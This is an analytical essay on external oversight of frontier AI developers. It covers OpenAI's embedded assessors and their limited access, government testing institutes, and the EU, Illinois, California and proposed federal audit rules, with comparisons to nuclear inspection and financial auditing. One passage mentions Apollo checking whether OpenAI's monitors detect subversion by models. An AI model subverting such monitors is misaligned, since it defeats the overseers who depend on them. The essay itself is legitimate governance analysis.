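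OpenAI needs some control over its employees' conversations with assessors. Employees cannot each decide which well-meaning outsiders to trust with trade secrets, and attackers have already targeted METR's systems. A workable protection for employees would have to distinguish careless disclosure from ordinary cooperation. OpenAI could write down which subjects an approved employee may discuss, promise not to punish honest mistakes within those subjects, and give written reasons before dismissing anyone over contact with an assessor. The company said in October that it would be "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith, so the promise not to punish them would only put its stated practice in writing.

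Somebody outside the employee's chain of management should also review such a dismissal. The three researchers addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board. A committee of directors isn't fully independent of the company, but it could read the confidential evidence and report whether the dismissal was related to safety work.

Employees also need a way to give a serious warning without a manager hearing it first. US inspectors general, who investigate federal agencies from within, generally may not identify an employee who complains to them unless the employee consents. OpenAI could adopt a similar rule and let any employee raise a safety concern with an assessor in confidence. The assessor still could not publish trade secrets, so the company would lose little beyond the chance to learn who raised the concern.

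### Short of an employee's access

OpenAI's chief executive had promised "employee-like access" in September. Mowshowitz accepts that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners and useful investigations. But he argues that the agreements do not provide the promised access, because they are short pilots in which assessors can speak only to certain people and cannot read Slack, the staff messaging system.

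Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She thought interviews mattered because employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI's announcement supports her count, since it mentions conversations with researchers when describing Apollo's and Transluce's work but not METR's or Goodfire's.

The assessors' lack of access to Slack messages is a serious limit. Official documents usually record what a company decided, while messages show what people knew beforehand and which objections they raised. An assessor who wanted to know why OpenAI's staff ignored the warning signs before the Hugging Face attack would start with their messages from those weeks. Slack messages also contain legal advice, personal matters and many trade secrets, so unrestricted access would be hard to justify. OpenAI could let assessors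 request the messages about a particular incident and have its lawyers remove only material in agreed categories.

Korbak called the September promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Balesni wrote that in his last week at OpenAI he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary after such a promise, and by his account nobody had a good answer. Both men have a grievance against the company, but the published terms support what they say about access.

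According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, Apollo holds that a truly independent evaluation needs the same access as an employee, including to records that a developer might prefer to hide. Apollo accepted less and called the pilot an ambitious first step. That is reasonable for an evaluator, because it can learn something from four months inside OpenAI and tell the public what it could not see. It would be less reasonable for OpenAI to later cite Apollo's presence as proof that it had kept its promise.

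OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase. A spokesperson told NPR that embedded evaluations have no settled standards yet, and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. She added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's assurance work, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for testing its safety claims. OpenAI also linked the agreements to the White House Accord, whose terms fall well short of what OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Mowshowitz suspects the company was replacing the stronger commitment with the weaker one, though he hopes he is wrong.

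There are good reasons to begin with a pilot. Neither side has much experience with the arrangement, and an early leak could discourage other developers from trying it. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, finds METR's scope extremely narrow but considers the agreements reasonable if better ones follow.

Mowshowitz's more important objection is that none of the assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which he thinks an embedded evaluator should do first. Apollo might find that OpenAI's monitors detect subversion reliably without learning whether anyone acts on their warnings. Transluce's planned return in 2027 comes closest to such a check, because it would cover how test results influence release decisions, but OpenAI has so far described this plan only as a shared intention.

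## Government testers and audit laws

From 2028, an Illinois law will require large AI developers to hire an auditor each year to check that they follow their own safety rules. None of OpenAI's four assessors has that job. A government can give testers a right of access that a company cannot withdraw, and can punish a company that refuses. But governments also have their own interests. In autumn 2026, Britain's official testers lost access to a new American model because the White House objected.

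### Institutes that test by agreement

Britain set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* calls it the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful AI models. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so a minister can direct its work. Parliament has given it no power to demand a model, so, like METR, it relies on developers agreeing to provide unreleased models. It does not certify models as safe and cannot delay a release.

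AISI publishes some of its evaluations and shares other results privately with developers. No law specifies what it must publish, so outsiders can learn little when it publishes nothing about a model.

The US equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST in the Department of Commerce. It also works by agreement, and OpenAI and Anthropic promised in August 2024 to give it models before and after release. It needs no agreement to test models that anyone can download. In autumn 2025 it published a comparison of American models with those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the Commerce Secretary presented the results as proof that American AI was ahead. The tests may have been sound, but the Commerce Department is also responsible for promoting American industry.

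Politicians can redirect either institute without changing a law. The Trump administration did so in 2025, when it gave CAISI its present name, dropping the word "safety".

### The block on British testing

In late September 2026 the White House asked leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to stop giving AISI their unreleased models. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) reports the administration's argument that the developers are American and the United States should check their systems first. Citing Politico, it adds that the companies did not object. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that Anthropic stopped British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1.

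LBC calls the measure a ban, while The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* calls it a request. The difference had little practical effect because the companies complied. A year earlier, the UK Government's *Memorandum of Understanding* with the United States had said that both countries intended to combine their expertise in evaluations, but it gave AISI no right to test anything.

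The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had reversed its decision after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. He announced the change the next day. He was confident that AISI could test the latest models, but said that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The block lasted about two weeks, but that can be long enough for testers to miss the chance to test a model before its release. AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

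A British law could only partly solve this problem. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, so that a developer could not refuse by choice. But if the US government forbade a company to hand over its model, the company would have to break one country's rules or leave the British market. Britain's dependence on American goodwill may also affect what AISI publishes, because ministers who have just asked the US government for a favour have a reason not to embarrass American companies.

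### What the European Commission can demand

The European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model without the developer's consent. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows this when the developer's documents are not enough to establish whether the model complies, or when the Commission wants to investigate a risk of large-scale harm. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026. It chooses the evaluators and can appoint outside experts who are independent of AI developers. It can demand access through an API or by other means, and can ask for source code.

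A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also call on a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a developer that doesn't comply.

This mandate is much stronger than AISI's, but it suits an investigation better than a quick pre-release test. The Commission will usually ask for documents first, and may then hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before it demands access. The Act does not require the Commission to publish its findings. The power is so new that nobody knows how often the Commission will use it.

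The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, covers routine testing. Developers that sign the Code agree to let independent external evaluators test their most capable models, but the developers choose the evaluators. They can skip this outside evaluation if the model is similar to another that they have already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The second exception makes sense because few people can do the work, but a developer could abuse it by describing the job so narrowly that nobody qualifies.

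Outside evaluators' reports go to the Commission along with the developer's own, and the evaluators keep control over publication. The Code also includes a limited safe harbour, under which signatories give some outside researchers free access after release and promise not to sue those who follow its conditions. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025, but the Act still applies to it, so it has to show in some other way that it complies.

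### Illinois: audits against a company's own promises

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that California and New York had already imposed safety duties on large developers, but that neither state requires an annual independent audit.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers that build the largest AI models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. From 2028, they must also hire an outside auditor every year to check that they have met these duties.

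The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The payment cannot depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a joint business like the one between Accenture and Anthropic would count.

The auditor can see all "materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything the developer has published. For security, the developer can forbid copying and note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises. The Act does not mention interviews with staff. It protects safety employees who report a serious danger to state or federal authorities or to certain people inside the company, but it does not cover reports to the auditor. This protection would do little for someone in the position of Korbak, who said OpenAI dismissed him over his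 contacts with METR.

A bigger weakness is that the auditor checks each developer against the developer's own framework. The Act lists ten subjects that the framework must cover, including danger thresholds and cybersecurity, but largely lets the developer decide what to promise on each. Suppose one company promises to have two outside teams test each model for help with biological weapons, while another promises only to consider outside testing. The auditor must report a deviation if the first company uses only one team, but the second can pass without any outside testing as long as it considered it. Companies therefore have a reason to promise less. The public can at least compare their promises, and a company that makes a major change to its framework must publish a justification within 30 days.

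The developer must publish a summary of the audit and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer decides what to redact, but must describe and justify each redaction and keep the original text for five years. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy. If they ask for the report, the Act entitles them only to a version with the permitted redactions, so the officials who enforce the law may see no more of the report than the public does. However, another clause assumes that the agency and attorney general may sometimes hold the full text.

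A bad audit report has no automatic consequences, and the Act gives nobody the power to stop a release because of an audit. The attorney general can sue a developer for breaking its own framework, and the audit would be useful evidence. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, and 0.005% for one that takes in $20 billion.

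### California: rules for auditors but no duty to hire one

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws about AI auditors on 9 September 2026. One, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". These organizations can accept market-rate payment from the companies they assess, but cannot depend on those companies for their operations or management. No developer has to hire one, and the office of Sen. McNerney, the law's author, calls the framework voluntary.

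SB 813 gives developers a legal incentive to commission an audit. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that met the state's standards counts as relevant evidence, though it does not decide the case. But the bill does not require developers to publish the results. A company could advertise a good audit and keep a bad one private, though a plaintiff might obtain the bad one through the court.

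A California State Assembly committee analysed an earlier, more ambitious version of the bill, which would have created a new commission to write two sets of standards, one for minimum legal compliance and one for advanced safety. The final law leaves the work to an existing agency, with advice from working groups that must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

The second law regulates the auditors. From 2029, it will prohibit anyone from selling or conducting certain AI audits without being registered, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with a company while they are auditing it, a rule that AEF-1 lacks.

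An earlier draft would also have stopped auditors from examining a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months, or from joining it in the 12 months after the audit. The final law instead bars auditors with any relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence. This covers more kinds of conflict but will be harder to enforce than a fixed period.

According to Citizen Portal, the California Chamber of Commerce told lawmakers that a registry was premature because there were no objective standards for judging AI auditors, and predicted that it would "breed distrust". A supporter replied that businesses could not work without audited accounts. The timetable partly meets the Chamber's objection, because SB 813's criteria are due a year before the registry. But those criteria apply only to auditors that want the state's designation, so registration alone will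 be weak evidence of an auditor's competence.

### The FRONTIER Act

In July, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The federal bill would require large developers to have a yearly audit like the one in Illinois, but would also give the auditor access to staff and systems. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI over three years would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Department of Commerce.

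The verifier would judge whether the company's safeguards were adequate, not only whether it followed its own rules. Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The chance that a model helps someone make a weapon is hard to estimate, and there is no agreed way to weigh it against benefits such as faster medical research. A lenient verifier could approve almost any useful model by assuming large benefits.

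The bill is stronger on reporting. At least every six months, the verifier would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for a softer draft before officials saw it. The verifier would also have to describe any significant limits on its access.

A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only on a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day.

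Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promotes this model of licensed verifiers, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to act earlier, by pressing companies to close gaps in their safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent. This objection is reasonable because most faults a good evaluator finds will be serious but not emergencies.

The bill's prospects are uncertain. By September it had not moved beyond two House committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026), and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January. Democrats won both chambers in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues think it is unclear what form AI legislation will take (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Frank Pallone will probably become chairman of one of the two committees (Keith, *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*,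 2026). A senior OpenAI executive has endorsed mandatory audits (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

If the bill passes, it would override state laws on the same subjects, and Trahan's office names the Illinois law as one of them. Congress could therefore cancel the Illinois audits before the first one takes place.

### The White House Accord compared with the laws

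| Mandate | Who chooses the tester | Who pays | Access | Who sees the report | What follows a bad one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | European Commission | European Commission | API or other means; source code | Commission; no duty to publish | Demand to reduce the risk or withdraw the model; fines |
| EU Code of Practice | Developer | Not fixed | "Appropriate" | Commission; the evaluator may publish | Commission may investigate |
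| Illinois law, from 2028 | Developer | Developer | Necessary materials | State and public, redacted | Possible lawsuit, up to $1 million or $3 million per violation |
| California laws | Developer, if it wants an audit | Developer | By contract | No duty to publish | Possible evidence in court |
| FRONTIER Act verifier (bill) | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer, under federal rules on funding | Records, staff and systems | Government and developer together | Emergency order if the risk is imminent |
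| White House Accord | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

The six signatories of the White House Accord promised only that they would work with an outside auditor or evaluator. A company could meet that promise by hiring a friendly consultant for a week and keeping the result private. Nobody can fine a company that breaks the promise. The Accord's one advantage is that companies can act on it immediately, more than a year before the first Illinois audit is due.

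President Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for binding safety rules, but The Business Times suggests his position may be shifting. On 9 October his new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models. It is unclear what would happen to a company that refused.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps its own inspectors at every nuclear power plant, normally at least two per site. The inspectors are public employees, and although plant operators' fees cover most of the NRC's budget, operators cannot choose the inspectors or reduce the inspectors' pay. Federal rules require operators to give inspectors free office space and the same immediate access as regular plant employees. Plant staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. The NRC publishes most of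 its inspection reports, limits how long an inspector stays at one site, and can order a plant to shut down.

METR staff have similar access at Anthropic, but only for as long as Anthropic agrees. A nuclear operator must admit inspectors to keep its licence, so the NRC can write a frank report without risking its access the following year.

Government inspectors can still face pressure. In 2001 NRC staff prepared to order the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down by the end of the year so that workers could look for cracks in its reactor. The operator asked for more time, and the NRC let it run until February 2002. Workers then discovered that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining, even though the plant had resident inspectors throughout. The NRC's Inspector General concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to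 spare the company money.

The comparison with nuclear inspection is weaker on standards, because an AI inspector would have no agreed limit to enforce, even with perfect access. A nuclear inspector can check a plant against detailed licence conditions, including some that specify when the operator must shut the reactor down. An AI developer in the United States needs no such licence. From 2027, Illinois will require large developers to file a disclosure statement before they operate there, but the statement covers ownership and contact details rather than safety.

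The funding would be easier to copy. Illinois will charge large developers a share of the state's cost of administering its law. Lawmakers could use the same kind of levy to pay for the audits and let the agency choose the auditors.

### Politics, staff and secrecy

Government testers may serve their government's interests. The White House blocked AISI for reasons of national control. Britain wants to lead international efforts on AI safety, so it may prefer findings that make its institute look important. Even a statute offers limited protection. The Secretary of Defense cut the staff of the Pentagon's test office without changing its legal powers.

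Defenders of public oversight reply that a law can limit political interference. The FRONTIER Act would make the Secretary of Commerce justify an emergency order at a hearing and, if necessary, in court, and the Government Accountability Office would report each year on the verifiers' independence. But a verifier would need to show only that it was independent of the AI industry. The Secretary would appoint the official who grants and revokes licences, and an administration that wanted faster releases could use that power against strict verifiers.

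Governments also struggle to hire experts whom AI companies can pay far more. Illinois has given the work to its emergency management agency, which also oversees nuclear safety in the state but has not worked on AI for long. Fathom proposes that officials license competing private verifiers and let them improve the methods. A government would then need fewer experts, but still enough to recognise a bad verifier. AISI's example suggests that a well-funded public body can recruit them.

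The third objection is secrecy. Illinois exempts unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers from its freedom of information law, and the European Commission must protect trade secrets. Defenders answer that attackers could use a full report to learn how to exploit a model. They can add that the public needs to know less if an official can read everything and act on it. That second argument supports the FRONTIER Act well, because officials would receive the verifier's reports directly. It works less well for Illinois, where officials may see only what the company chose to leave in the report.

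### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Illinois, California and the FRONTIER Act all let the developer choose its auditor. Companies have chosen their own financial auditors for decades, and some of those audits have failed badly. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron until shortly before Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work.

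Defenders reply that legislators reformed audits instead of abandoning them. In 2002 Congress created a public board to inspect audit firms and required a committee of outside directors to choose the auditor. The American AI audit laws include little of this, so AI auditors still depend on their clients to rehire them.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence that changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can make their reports more accurate. Factories there used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Esther Duflo and three other economists ran the experiment with 473 factories and published the results in 2013. For about half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and re-measured some of their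 readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment made these changes together, so it does not show which mattered most.

The FRONTIER Act would use a different incentive, the threat of losing a licence. The government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if the verifier had approved a model that turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had reported the problem and recommended a suitable repair.

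The threat of losing a licence would encourage a verifier to report honestly only if a concealed weakness were likely enough to be discovered. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a verifier finds a weakness and reporting it carries a 30% chance of losing a client worth $20 million. Reporting would then cost the verifier $6 million on average. If its licence is worth $100 million and there is a 2% chance that somebody discovers the weakness later, staying silent would cost only $2 million on average. If officials re-examined enough models to raise that chance to 10%, staying silent would cost $10 million, and reporting would be cheaper.

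Rechecking an audit is harder for AI than for pollution. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same chimney, but a second AI verifier may get a different result, especially if the developer has updated the model since the first test. Officials would need the version that the first verifier tested and a record of how it ran the tests. Illinois requires companies to keep the unredacted report for as long as a model is in use and for five years afterwards, but does not require them to keep the model.
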